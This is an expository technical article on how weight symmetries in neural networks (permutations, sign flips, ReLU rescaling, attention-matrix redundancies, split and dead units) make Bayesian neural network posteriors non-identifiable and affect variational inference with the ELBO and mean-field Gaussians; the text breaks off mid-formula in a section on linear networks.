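# Weight-space non-identifiability in Bayesian neural networks and its effect on variational inference

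## Bayesian neural networks and variational inference

Weight-space non-identifiability means that many different settings of a neural network's weights compute the same function, so they cannot be distinguished using data. This does little harm in ordinary training, which needs only one good setting. It matters more for a Bayesian neural network, whose weights have a prior distribution that is updated with data to give a posterior distribution. The posterior is too complicated to compute, so practitioners replace it with a simpler distribution. The most common way to choose the replacement is variational inference, which scores candidates by comparing distributions on weights, although the user of the network sees only functions.

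### Prior, likelihood, posterior and prediction

A neural network passes an input x through a series of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds constants called biases, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the results. The vector w contains all the weights and biases, and f(x; w) is the network's output. Weight space is the set of all possible w, and function space is the set of input-output functions.

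Suppose the data D consist of N inputs xₙ with targets yₙ. The likelihood p(D | w) is the probability that the network with weights w assigns to the observed targets. In regression this is usually a Gaussian centred on the network's output; in classification a function called the softmax turns the outputs into class probabilities. In both cases the weights enter the likelihood only through the function they compute:

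p(D | w) = ∏ₙ p(yₙ | f(xₙ; w))

The prior p(w) describes the weights before any data arrive. The standard choice is an isotropic Gaussian, in which every weight independently has mean zero and the same variance σ₀². Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D), where p(D) = ∫ p(D | w) p(w) dw

The denominator p(D) is the evidence, or marginal likelihood. To predict the target y\* at a new input x\*, a Bayesian does not pick one w but averages over all of them:

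p(y\* | x\*, D) = ∫ p(y\* | f(x\*; w)) p(w | D) dw

This is the predictive distribution. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) compares it to an ensemble of infinitely many networks, each weighted by its posterior probability. The prediction spreads out where the plausible networks disagree about x\*, so confidence should fall on inputs unlike the training data. This is the main practical attraction of the approach.

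Both integrals run over as many dimensions as the network has weights. They have exact solutions for a model that is linear in its weights, with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, but a neural network's nonlinear layers rule these out. Numerical integration on a grid is also infeasible, because ten grid points per weight would mean 10¹⁰⁰⁰ evaluations for a network of only a thousand weights. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) still describes exact inference as generally intractable, because the posterior has so many dimensions and often has many separate peaks, or modes.

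One way around the problem is Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of algorithms that explore weight space and are guaranteed to produce samples from the exact posterior if run long enough. Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016) explain in *Variational Inference* that variational inference lacks this guarantee but tends to be faster and handle large data sets better.

### The evidence lower bound

Variational inference turns integration into optimisation. The practitioner picks a family of manageable distributions q(w) and searches it for the member closest to the posterior. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the expected log ratio of two densities, with the expectation taken under the first:

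KL(q ‖ p) = E_q[log q(w) − log p(w)]

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is never negative and equals zero only if the two distributions are the same. It is not symmetric, so KL(q ‖ p) and KL(p ‖ q) generally differ. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

The divergence from q to the posterior contains the unknown evidence, so nobody can evaluate it directly. Substituting Bayes' theorem and rearranging gets round this in two lines:

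KL(q ‖ p(w | D)) = E_q[log q(w) − log p(w) − log p(D | w)] + log p(D)

log p(D) = { E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ p(w)) } + KL(q ‖ p(w | D))

The expression in braces is the evidence lower bound (ELBO). The left-hand side of the second line does not depend on q, so increasing the ELBO reduces the divergence from q to the posterior by the same amount, and maximising the ELBO minimises the divergence. The ELBO is a lower bound on log p(D) because the last term is non-negative.

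Variational inference tries to reduce the KL divergence from q to the posterior, but the KL divergence that the program evaluates is the one in the ELBO, from q to the prior. This term depends only on two distributions that the practitioner chose. The ELBO's other term, the expected log-likelihood, rises when q concentrates on weights that explain the data. A program can estimate it by sampling weights from q and running the network. The ELBO thus balances fit to the data against departure from the prior.

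### The mean-field Gaussian

In the usual family for neural networks, every weight is an independent Gaussian with its own mean mᵢ and variance σᵢ²:

q(w) = ∏ᵢ N(wᵢ; mᵢ, σᵢ²)

A mean-field Gaussian needs two numbers per weight, a mean and a variance, where an ordinary network needs one. It cannot represent correlations between weights. A full covariance matrix could, but its number of entries grows with the square of the number of weights, which makes it infeasible for a large network.

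Against the isotropic Gaussian prior, the KL divergence has a closed form:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σᵢ [ log(σ₀/σᵢ) + (mᵢ² + σᵢ²)/(2σ₀²) − ½ ]

Each weight adds its own term to the KL divergence. The logarithm in that term grows as the standard deviation of q shrinks, and the squared mean grows as the mean moves away from zero. With σ₀ = 1, a weight that q holds near 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds about 2.3 nats, while a weight left at its prior, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, adds nothing. Moving a weight from the prior to the first of these distributions is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the expected log-likelihood by at least that much.

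In 1993 Hinton and van Camp derived the formula from data compression in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*. In their setup, a receiver already has the training inputs, and a sender communicates the targets by sending a network's weights and then the network's errors. Less precise weights take fewer bits to send but make the errors larger. The net expected description length of a noisy weight is exactly the KL divergence from its Gaussian to the prior. They could calculate the expected error exactly only for networks with one hidden layer and linear outputs.

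The method was then little used for eighteen years. In *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* (2011), Graves attributed this to the difficulty of solving the required integrals by hand. He instead estimated them by sampling weights from q, which made the method applicable to almost any differentiable network. On a speech-recognition benchmark, the resulting network misidentified 23.8% of phonemes, compared with 27.1% for maximum likelihood. Four years later, Blundell and colleagues made the gradient estimates unbiased and allowed non-Gaussian priors. Their algorithm, Bayes by Backprop, draws standard Gaussian noise εᵢ, sets wᵢ = mᵢ + σᵢεᵢ, and uses ordinary backpropagation to adjust both the means and the standard deviations.

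Mean-field Gaussians are still in use. *VIKING* (Fadel, Roy and colleagues, 2025) describes IVON as the apparent state of the art for this family. IVON is an optimiser from 2024 that fits a mean-field Gaussian with Newton-like steps. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) applies it to reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and reports that it performs about as well as AdamW, a standard optimiser for ordinary networks, with little extra running time. But good training performance does not show that q resembles the posterior. Fadel and colleagues found nearly the same variance on every weight of an IVON network for image classification, which they took as a sign of an inaccurate approximation. In *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference*, Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues (2022) set out to explain reports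 that mean-field networks underfit severely when the model is large and the data set small.

### What the direction of the divergence does

Variational inference minimises KL(q ‖ posterior), which is an expectation under q. The penalty is heavy where q puts probability and the posterior has almost none. Regions where q has no probability contribute nothing to the expectation, even if the posterior has probability there.

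A two-dimensional example shows the first consequence. Suppose the target is a Gaussian whose two coordinates have variance 1 and correlation 0.9. The best mean-field Gaussian has the right mean, but each of its variances is only 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. A wider Gaussian would place too much probability where the long, narrow target has little. Blei and colleagues describe this underestimation of variance as a common effect of mean-field inference.

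The second consequence concerns targets with several modes. Let the target p be an equal mixture of two Gaussians of standard deviation 1, ten units apart, and let q be a copy of one of them. Wherever q has probability, the target's density is about half of q's, so KL(q ‖ p) is about log 2, or 0.69 nats, and moving the other mode further away would not change this. KL(p ‖ q) is about 24 nats, because half of the target's probability lies where q has almost none. Minimising KL(p ‖ q) therefore stretches q over both modes, while minimising KL(q ‖ p) usually leaves it on one, a behaviour called mode-seeking. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) describes a local minimum of KL(q ‖ p) at each mode once the two are far enough apart. Minimising KL(p ‖ q) instead is difficult because estimating it requires samples from the target, and if those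 were available, the approximation would be unnecessary.

A more flexible variational family does not reliably prevent the approximation from collapsing onto one mode. In *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference*, Soletskyi, Gabrié and Loureiro (2024) fitted a normalizing flow, a neural network that transforms simple noise into a flexible distribution, to a mixture of two Gaussians. The flow covered both modes when they were 5 units apart. When they were 6.2 units apart, gradient descent ended with the flow covering only one, although it could still have represented both.

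Mode-seeking has long been considered harmless for redundant models. If several modes differ only in how they label the same solution, a q that fits one of them misses no other solution. Blei and colleagues argue that one mode is enough for predicting new observations in clustering models, where swapping the names of two clusters produces a second, identical mode.

The reassurance depends on the modes being well separated. Gelberg, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries*, fitted a single Gaussian to an equal mixture of two, starting the optimisation on one component to favour mode-seeking. When the components were up to about five standard deviations apart, the fitted mean still moved to the midpoint, and the fitted variance was larger than that of either component. The Gaussian stayed on one mode only when the components were farther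 apart. The arithmetic above suggests that this is because fitting one of two distant modes incurs a fixed penalty of log 2, while the penalty for covering both grows roughly with the square of the distance between them, so it can be the smaller penalty only when the modes are close. A compromise between modes that represent different functions may even be useful, but if the modes represent the same function, the weights between them may compute a different one and fit the data worse.

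### Distributions on functions

Drawing w at random and forming f(·; w) produces a random function. A distribution on weights therefore induces a distribution on functions: the probability of a set A of functions is the probability of all the weight settings whose functions lie in A,

q_F(A) = q({w : f(·; w) ∈ A})

The prior and the posterior induce distributions on functions in the same way. At any finite list of inputs, the induced distribution is the joint distribution of the network's outputs. Two weight distributions that induce the same distribution on functions give identical predictions at every input and have the same expected log-likelihood, because the likelihood depends on w only through f. Rudner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, call this induced distribution the primary object of interest in most settings.

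The KL term of the ELBO, however, is a function of the weight distribution. A network with two weights is enough to show the conflict. Let f(x; w) = w₁ · ReLU(w₂x), where ReLU(z) is z for positive z and zero otherwise. Dividing w₁ by any positive number and multiplying w₂ by the same number leaves the function unchanged. Now compare two mean-field Gaussians under a prior with σ₀ = 1:

| | Mean and standard deviation of w₁ | Mean and standard deviation of w₂ | KL divergence to the prior |
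|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 and 0.1 | 1 and 0.1 | 4.6 nats |
| Second | 0.1 and 0.01 | 10 and 1 | 54.1 nats |

Dividing w₁ by ten and multiplying w₂ by ten turns a draw from the first variational distribution into a draw from the second. The two induce the same distribution on functions, so they make the same predictions and fit any data set equally well. Their ELBOs nevertheless differ by 49.5 nats, and maximising the ELBO strongly favours the first. The gap arises here because the prior gives very little density to a weight near 10. A Bayesian who takes the prior on weights literally may see nothing wrong with this, but the choice between the two distributions does not affect any prediction. Burt, Ober and colleagues (2020) note more generally in *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space* that, unless each setting of the parameters gives a different function, the ELBO computed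 on parameters depends on how one parameterises the model, while the ELBO computed on functions does not.

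## Which weight settings give the same function

Rescaling the two weights of a small ReLU network is one of several ways to change a network's weights without changing its function. Some of these changes give each weight setting a finite number of separate equivalents, while others give it a continuous family of them. In variational inference, a Gaussian approximation can fit one isolated equivalent and leave out the rest, but it cannot match the shape of a curved family.

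### What counts as non-identifiability

A network is non-identifiable if two different weight settings w and w′ satisfy

f(x; w) = f(x; w′) for every input x.

All the settings that compute the same function as w form its equivalence class,

[w] = {w′ : f(x; w′) = f(x; w) for all x},

which Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, call a fibre. A weight symmetry is a one-to-one transformation T of weight space with f(x; T(w)) = f(x; w) for all x and all w. Applying the known symmetries to w produces members of [w], but perhaps not all of them.

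Over-parameterisation is different from non-identifiability. Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, call a network over-parameterised if it has more hidden units than it needs to represent the process behind the data. A network with no surplus units can still be non-identifiable. For example, tanh(x) needs one hidden unit, and −tanh(−x) is the same function with different weights. Surplus units enlarge the equivalence classes further.

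Non-identifiability also differs from having too little data to choose between functions. The linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ fits a single observation in infinitely many ways, yet it is identifiable, because any two different weight vectors give different outputs at some input, and an observation there would distinguish them. When weights are non-identifiable, different weight vectors can give the same function, so no observation can distinguish them. Rügamer (2026) notes in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* that if the posterior concentrates on one equivalence class as the data set grows, the variance of the predictions vanishes, while the weights can remain as uncertain as before.

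### Permutations and sign flips

The order of the units in a hidden layer is arbitrary. Take a network with one input and two tanh units:

f(x) = 2 tanh(3x + 1) − tanh(x)

Suppose a network with one input, two hidden units and one output has incoming weights (3, 1), hidden biases (1, 0) and outgoing weights (2, −1). Swapping the hidden units changes these to (1, 3), (0, 1) and (−1, 2). This is a different point in weight space, but it gives the same function because the output is still the sum of the same two terms.

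For a network with L layers of weights and d₁, …, d_{L−1} hidden units, let the permutation matrix P_l reorder hidden layer l. Gelberg and colleagues write the new weights as

W₁′ = P₁ᵀW₁, W_l′ = P_lᵀW_lP_{l−1} for 1 < l < L, W_L′ = W_LP_{L−1}.

The hidden biases become P_lᵀb_l, and the output biases don't change. The activation function acts on each unit separately, so reordering its inputs only reorders its outputs, and the factor P_l in the next layer restores the original order.

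These permutations form a group, the product of the symmetric groups S_{d₁} × … × S_{d_{L−1}}, with

d₁! d₂! ⋯ d_{L−1}!

elements. One hidden layer of 10 units gives 3,628,800 permutations, and two hidden layers of 100 units give about 9 × 10³¹⁵. Each permutation produces a different weight setting unless the network contains exact duplicates of a unit.

Odd activation functions, those with σ(−z) = −σ(z), also allow sign flips. Reversing the sign of a tanh unit's incoming weights and bias reverses the sign of its output, and reversing its outgoing weights cancels that change. In the example, 2 tanh(3x + 1) becomes −2 tanh(−3x − 1). Zhao and colleagues cite Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen (1993) for this symmetry. Each unit can be flipped independently, so flips and permutations together give a layer of d units 2ᵈ d! equivalent settings, or about 3.7 billion for 10 units.

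The logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) has a similar redundancy, although it is not odd. Its values at z and −z add up to one, so negating a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged if each old outgoing weight is added to the corresponding bias in the next layer. ReLU has no such sign flip for a single unit.

### Rescaling and shifts

For any α > 0, ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z). Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, give the resulting symmetry for hidden unit i in layer l, with its bias included:

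- multiply row i of W_l and entry i of b_l by α
- divide column i of W_{l+1} by α

2 ReLU(3x + 1), ReLU(6x + 2) and 20 ReLU(0.3x + 0.1) are the same function, because multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by any α > 0 and dividing its outgoing weights by α leaves the function unchanged. Every hidden unit has its own α, so a ReLU network with 200 hidden units typically has equivalence classes of at least 200 dimensions. Leaky ReLU, which replaces the zero half of ReLU with a shallow slope, has the same symmetry.

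Some common network components allow further weight changes that leave the predictions the same, as Zhao and colleagues describe. Batch normalisation standardises each unit's values across a batch of examples, so multiplying the unit's incoming weights by a positive number has no effect, and no other layer has to compensate. In a classifier, adding the same vector to the final-layer weights of every class adds the same amount to every class score, which does not change the softmax probabilities. Scores of (2, 0) and (5, 3) both give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The raw outputs differ in this case, but the likelihood uses only the probabilities.

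### Split units and dead units

A wider network can divide one unit's work among several. Kobialka and colleagues consider copies of a ReLU unit in which copy m has all the original incoming and outgoing weights multiplied by √ρ_m, where the fractions ρ_m are non-negative and sum to one. With fractions of 0.36 and 0.64,

2 ReLU(3x) = 1.2 ReLU(1.8x) + 1.6 ReLU(2.4x).

The fractions can vary continuously, and rescaling each copy separately gives further splits. A tanh unit can be split in fewer ways, because its copies must keep the original incoming weights and bias, up to sign, and only the outgoing weight can be divided among them, as in 2 tanh(3x) = 0.5 tanh(3x) + 1.5 tanh(3x).

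A surplus unit can also be dead, meaning it contributes nothing. If its outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights and bias can take any value. If it is a ReLU unit whose input is never positive, its outgoing weights can take any value.

Rügamer states informally that, for one-hidden-layer ReLU networks without biases, every wider network that computes the same function as a non-degenerate, identifiable network consists of collinear copies of that network's units (copies whose weights point in the same direction) and perhaps some zero units. The statement leaves out units that cancel, such as 5 ReLU(x) − 5 ReLU(x). Such pairs cannot occur in the smallest-norm weights for a function, because deleting them would reduce the norm.

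Surplus units also change the geometry of permutations. Zhao and colleagues report a proof by Şimşek and colleagues (2021) that one extra unit per layer joins all the permuted copies of a minimal tanh network into a single connected set. To see how, suppose a layer holds units A and B and a spare with outgoing weight zero:

1. Move the spare's incoming weights to A's values, then gradually transfer A's outgoing weight to the spare.
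2. Unit A is now free. Move its incoming weights to B's values and transfer B's outgoing weight to it.
3. Unit B is now free. Move its incoming weights to A's old values and transfer the spare's outgoing weight to it.

A and B have now swapped places, and the function stayed the same throughout.

### Attention layers

Transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, have much larger continuous redundancies. An attention head scores pairs of positions using a query matrix W_Q and a key matrix W_K, and the scores depend only on the product W_QW_Kᵀ. If the head has dimension d_k, then for any invertible d_k × d_k matrix g,

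(W_Qg⁻¹)(W_Kgᵀ)ᵀ = W_QW_Kᵀ.

In an attention head with one-dimensional queries and keys, a query weight of 6 and a key weight of 1 give the same scores as weights of 2 and 3, because the weights affect the scores only through their product. Zhao and colleagues describe the same freedom for the value and output matrices, where an invertible d_v × d_v matrix applied to one can be cancelled by applying its inverse to the other. Reordering the h heads also leaves the function unchanged, which adds h! permutations.

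In an attention layer with 12 heads of dimension 64 and a model width of 768, the matrices g account for 12 × (64² + 64²) = 98,304 redundant dimensions, about 4% of the layer's 2.36 million weights. ReLU rescaling gives one redundant dimension per hidden unit, so a ReLU network would need 98,304 hidden units to have as many.

### Redundancies that depend on the data

All the transformations so far preserve the network's outputs at every input. Zhao and colleagues distinguish them from data-dependent symmetries, which preserve the outputs only on a particular set of inputs.

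Translations, which add a fixed vector to the weights, are the simplest case. Suppose a linear model has one observation, at x = (1, 1). The weights (2, 1) and (3, 0) both predict 3 there, because their difference (1, −1) is orthogonal to the input. At the unobserved input x = (1, 0), they predict 2 and 3. Adding a vector v to the weights leaves every fitted value unchanged if v·xₙ = 0 for all observed inputs xₙ. A nonzero v with this property always exists when the inputs have more coordinates than there are observations. Adding v to the incoming weights of any unit in a network's first hidden layer also leaves the fitted values unchanged. Gelberg and colleagues credit Kurle and colleagues with the analysis of these translations in variational inference.

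In nonlinear networks, different weights can also give the same outputs on all the observed inputs but different outputs elsewhere. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres, 2021) gives the example ReLU(x + a) − a with a > 0. This function equals x whenever x ≥ −a, so a = 1 and a = 2 give the same outputs if all the observed inputs are at least 1. At x = −3, the output is −1 for a = 1 and −2 for a = 2.

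Weight settings that give the same outputs at the observed inputs but different outputs elsewhere are not equivalent by the definition above. The expected log-likelihood term in the ELBO can't distinguish between them, because it uses only the observed inputs. Uncertainty about which of them is right is still useful, because it should make the network less confident at new inputs, while uncertainty about which permutation is right is not useful, because every permutation gives the same function.

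### When the list is complete

A list of symmetries is complete if it connects every pair of weight settings that compute the same function.

This question is nearly settled for tanh networks. Zhao and colleagues cite Sussmann (1992) for the result that, under certain conditions, permutations and sign flips account for all equivalent weight settings. *Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso* (2020) restates the theorem for one hidden layer and one output. The network must be irreducible, meaning that no unit has a zero outgoing weight or a constant output, and no two units have the same incoming weights and bias up to sign. Irreducible networks are exactly those that no network with fewer units can reproduce. For an irreducible network with d hidden units, exactly 2ᵈ d! weight settings therefore give the same function. Farrugia-Roberts characterised the equivalent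 weight settings of reducible networks in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (2023).

Fefferman extended the result to several hidden layers in 1994. According to *Neural network identifiability for a family of sigmoidal nonlinearities* (2019), he thought his assumptions were stronger than necessary and suggested looking for minimal conditions. Vlačić and Bölcskei then settled the identifiability question for tanh networks in *Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability* (2020).

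ReLU networks with one hidden layer are almost as simple. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, credit Petzka and colleagues (2020) with showing that permutation and rescaling are the only redundancies for generic weights, meaning all weights outside a set of zero volume. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues give an exception:

ReLU(2x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂)

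Reversing the sign inside all three units leaves the function unchanged, because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z and the three expressions inside the units sum to zero. A prior with a density assigns probability zero to weight settings with such exact coincidences. But weights close to such a setting still have near-equivalents, and a modest data set may not be enough to tell them apart.

With more hidden layers, additional redundancies occupy a positive volume of weight space. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, call them hidden symmetries. One cause is that the second hidden layer receives only non-negative inputs. A unit there with negative weights and a negative bias is always off, so small changes to its weights have no effect. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues provide a less obvious case with one unit per layer:

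ReLU(ReLU(x + a) − 1 − a) = ReLU(x − 1) for every a > 0

Changing *a* moves the point at which the first unit switches on. The second unit is still off at that point, so the point cannot be determined from the output.

The theorems for deep ReLU networks cover only some weight settings or some architectures. Phuong and Lampert (2020) studied networks whose layers never get wider from input to output. According to Bona-Pellissier and colleagues, Phuong and Lampert proved that each such architecture has a weight setting that is unique up to permutation and rescaling, at least among generic settings. Grigsby and colleagues studied networks in which every hidden layer is at least as wide as the input, and found that a positive volume of weight settings has no hidden symmetries. Neither theorem implies that most weight settings lack hidden symmetries.

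Bona-Pellissier and colleagues instead give conditions on the particular network. Suppose two networks of the same architecture agree on a set Ω of inputs. Permutation and rescaling connect their weights if both satisfy the following:

- Each hidden layer's weight matrix has full row rank, so no hidden layer is wider than the layer before it.
- Each hidden unit switches on or off somewhere in the interior of the set of values that reach its layer from Ω.
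- Wherever a unit switches, the later layers pass the change on to the output.
- The switching points of later layers do not fill a complete hyperplane, which would make them look like those of an earlier layer.

The second condition requires Ω to contain an open region. A finite data set is never enough for this theorem, however large it is.

Gegenfurtner and colleagues went further for a narrower class, networks with two hidden layers in which the first has at least two units and is no wider than the input. For generic weights, they found that permutation and rescaling are the whole story unless the second hidden layer has one of three sign patterns:

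- a unit whose weights and bias are all negative
- a unit whose weights and bias are all positive
- positive weights from one first-layer unit to every second-layer unit, with all other weights and biases in the layer negative

With n₁ and n₂ units in the two hidden layers, the share of weight space without further redundancies lies between

1 − n₂2^(−n₁) − n₁2^(−n₁n₂) and (1 − 2^(−(n₁+1)))^(n₂).

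For a ball centred on zero, the share is 84% to 92% with two layers of 5 units and 99.0% to 99.5% with two layers of 10. Since only signs matter, the share is also the probability under an isotropic Gaussian prior.

Greater depth seems to make hidden symmetries much more common. Grigsby and colleagues drew 5,000 random initialisations for each of several architectures and estimated how many independent ways small weight changes could alter the function. They then counted the networks that reached the theoretical maximum, which is what one would expect without hidden symmetries:

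| Units per hidden layer (and inputs) | Three hidden layers | Five hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 1% |
| 10 | 48% | 3% |
| 15 | 66% | 5% |

The method can underestimate these shares because it tests a finite number of inputs. The networks were also untrained, so the shares after training could differ.

Checking that each pair of consecutive layers is identifiable is not enough to show that a deep network is identifiable. Gegenfurtner and colleagues constructed networks with three hidden layers in which every such pair is identifiable but the whole network is not. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2026) still lists the existence and number of symmetries in general neural networks as open questions.

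### Which symmetries a Gaussian prior keeps

Weights that compute the same function have the same likelihood, but they need not have the same prior density. The density of the isotropic Gaussian depends only on the squared length of w:

p(w) ∝ exp(−‖w‖² / (2σ₀²))

Permutations reorder the entries of w, and sign flips negate some of them. Neither changes the length of w, so the prior is invariant to both. Gelberg and colleagues conclude that the posterior is also invariant to permutations, so if it has a mode at w, it has an equally high mode at every permuted copy of w.

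Rescaling does change the length. Let a contain a unit's incoming weights and bias, and let c contain its outgoing weights. After rescaling by α, they contribute

α²‖a‖² + ‖c‖²/α²

to ‖w‖². This is smallest when the two terms are equal, so the prior favours what Kobialka and colleagues call balanced weights. Take 2 ReLU(3x) and σ₀ = 1. The weights (3, 2) have squared length 13, the equivalent weights (6, 1) have 37, and the balanced weights (√6, √6) have 12. The prior density at (6, 1) is e⁻¹² times the density at (3, 2), or about six millionths of it.

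No proper prior on non-zero weights can stay the same under every rescaling. Rescaling a weight shifts its logarithm, and a distribution that is unchanged by every shift of an infinite line cannot have a total probability of one. Kobialka and colleagues note that the invariant prior for two such weights would be proportional to 1/(w₁w₂), which has an infinite integral.

The same test, whether ‖w‖² changes, settles the other cases:

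| Redundancy | Same output for | Isotropic Gaussian density |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation of units or attention heads | Every input | Unchanged |
| Sign flip of a tanh unit | Every input | Unchanged |
| Positive rescaling of a ReLU unit | Every input | Changes |
| Splitting a ReLU unit by factors √ρ_m | Every input | Unchanged relative to the original with zero units |
| Attention matrix g | Every input | Unchanged if g is a rotation or reflection; otherwise generally changes |
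| Common shift of softmax weights | Every input (class probabilities) | Changes |
| Translation orthogonal to the data | Observed inputs only | Changes |

A Gaussian prior with a non-zero mean generally breaks the sign-flip symmetry, and one with a different variance for every weight generally breaks the permutation symmetry. Giving each layer its own variance preserves the permutation symmetry, because permutations never move a weight to another layer.

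The effect of a broken symmetry does not fade as data accumulate. If w and w′ compute the same function, their likelihoods cancel in Bayes' theorem:

p(w | D) / p(w′ | D) = p(w) / p(w′)

Data can move posterior probability from one equivalence class to another, but the relative densities within a class remain those of the prior.

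## What the exact posterior over redundant weights looks like

Weight symmetries that leave the prior unchanged give the posterior exact copies of every mode. Spare hidden units join weight settings into continuous sets on which the likelihood is constant. Both effects matter for variational inference because the approximating distribution q has to match this posterior.

### Copies of every mode

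Let T be a weight symmetry that also leaves the prior density unchanged, such as a swap of two hidden units under an isotropic Gaussian prior. Since w and Tw have the same likelihood, Bayes' theorem gives

p(Tw | D) = p(D | Tw) p(Tw) / p(D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D) = p(w | D).

Permutations and sign flips also preserve volume, so the region around a mode has the same probability as the region around each of its copies.

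Wiese, Wimmer and colleagues (2023) used the posterior's symmetries to simplify prediction in *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry*. If there are G symmetries, weight space divides into G regions that are copies of one another, apart from their boundaries. The predictive distribution is G times the integral over any one region. A single layer of 128 tanh units has G ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵⁴. A sampler can move between regions, because samples scattered over many of them give the same predictions as samples collected in one.

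The copies make averages of the weights uninformative. In a tanh network, sign flips give every weight into or out of a hidden unit a posterior mean of zero, so a network with its weights set to the posterior mean would output a constant, whatever the training data, even though the predictive distribution may be excellent.

### More data does not settle the weights

Rügamer worked out what remains uncertain with unlimited data for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no biases. Suppose that the true function needs M₀ hidden units and the model has exactly M = M₀. The posterior then converges to

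(1/M!) Σ_π δ(πw\*),

an equal mixture of point masses at the M! permutations of w\*, the smallest-norm weights for the true function. The function is certain, but the order of the units is not. If the two outgoing weights are 1 and −1, half of the probability is on (1, −1) and half on (−1, 1), so each weight has mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is −1. For M units, the covariance matrix of one unit's weights is the spread Υ of the true units around their average, and the covariance between two different units is −Υ/(M − 1).

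The point masses need a qualification, because a fixed Gaussian prior does not confine the weights to the smallest norm. Take c · ReLU(ax) with a and c positive. Data can determine only the product β = ac. Writing a = √β eᵗ and c = √β e⁻ᵗ, the density of t given β is proportional to

exp(−β cosh(2t) / σ₀²)

however much data arrives. With β = σ₀ = 1, log a keeps a standard deviation of about 0.43, so a typically lies between 0.65 and 1.54. The mixture of point masses is therefore the right limit only if something else forces the weights towards the smallest norm, such as a prior that narrows as the data set grows.

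### Spare units

When M > M₀, the smallest-norm weights for the true function are no longer isolated points, because the model can split each true unit into copies scaled by the factors √ρ_m described earlier. An assignment specifies which model units copy which true unit.

The smallest case has two true units, A and B, and three model units. Each of the six assignments gives a curve along which one true unit's contribution moves between two model units. At the end of a curve, one model unit has zero weights and can start to take on part of either A's or B's contribution. The six curves join into a closed loop that passes through every ordering of A, B and the empty unit. The norm is constant along the loop, so the prior and posterior densities are too. The earlier route for swapping tanh units keeps the function constant but not the norm.

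Some splits can be more probable than others even though the density is constant, because there may be more volume around them. Kobialka and colleagues derive a symmetric Dirichlet distribution for the fractions ρ_m, a standard distribution for non-negative numbers that sum to one. Its concentration parameter is s/2, where s is the number of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights. Drawing the units from the Gaussian prior and computing each unit's share of their total squared length gives the same distribution. For a unit with five inputs and one output, split in two, the probability that a given copy has less than 1% of the total is about 1 in 100,000. So although the loop is connected, there is very little probability near the points where its curves meet.

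This conclusion depends on how one assigns probability to a set that has no volume. Measuring along the set itself gives a concentration parameter of ½, which favours lopsided splits, whereas using the volume of a thin tube around the set gives s/2. The derivation is also not entirely consistent, because it assumes that the volume in the remaining directions does not depend on the fractions but later multiplies by a volume that does.

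Rügamer's experiments are better evidence for s/2. The data came from a network with five inputs and five hidden units. The models had 5 to 40 hidden units, and the datasets had 64 to 16,384 observations. The sampled fractions closely followed the predicted distribution for groups of 2 to 14 copies. In the model with no spare units, predictions converged to the true function and the variance within a single ordering of the units vanished, while the total variance of the weights stayed roughly constant. The vanishing variance is hard to reconcile with the rescaling calculation unless the prior was narrow relative to the true weights, which would keep the posterior near the smallest norm.

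Leftover uncertainty about weights can harm methods that use it, such as elastic weight consolidation, which protects a network's performance on earlier tasks by penalising changes to weights that seem important. In a model with 20 units where five were enough, Rügamer found that redundancy inflated the estimated importance about sevenfold. Correcting for it reduced the error on a second task by about 0.125.

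### A linear network with M hidden units

Kobialka and colleagues study a simpler network in which the return to the prior can be calculated. It has one input, M linear hidden units and one output:

f(x) = Σₘ w₁ₘ w₂ₘ x

The network has 2M weights, but its function depends only on the slope β = Σₘ w₁ₘw₂ₘ. Suppose that the data have determined β exactly, and let every weight have the prior N(0, σ₀²). The posterior is then the prior conditioned on the slope. Three facts follow:

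- Each weight has mean zero, because reversing the signs of both weights of a unit changes nothing.
- The covariance between the two weights of a unit is exactly β/M, because the M products have the same expectation and add up to β.
- The variance of each weight approaches the prior variance σ₀² as M grows.

The variance can be calculated exactly. Given the incoming weights w₁, the slope is Gaussian with variance σ₀²‖w₁‖². Conditioning on its value and integrating over the length of w₁ gives

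Var(w₁ₘ) = (|β|/M) · K₍M₊₁₎⸝₂(|β|/σ₀²) / K₍M₋₁₎⸝₂(|β|/σ₀²),

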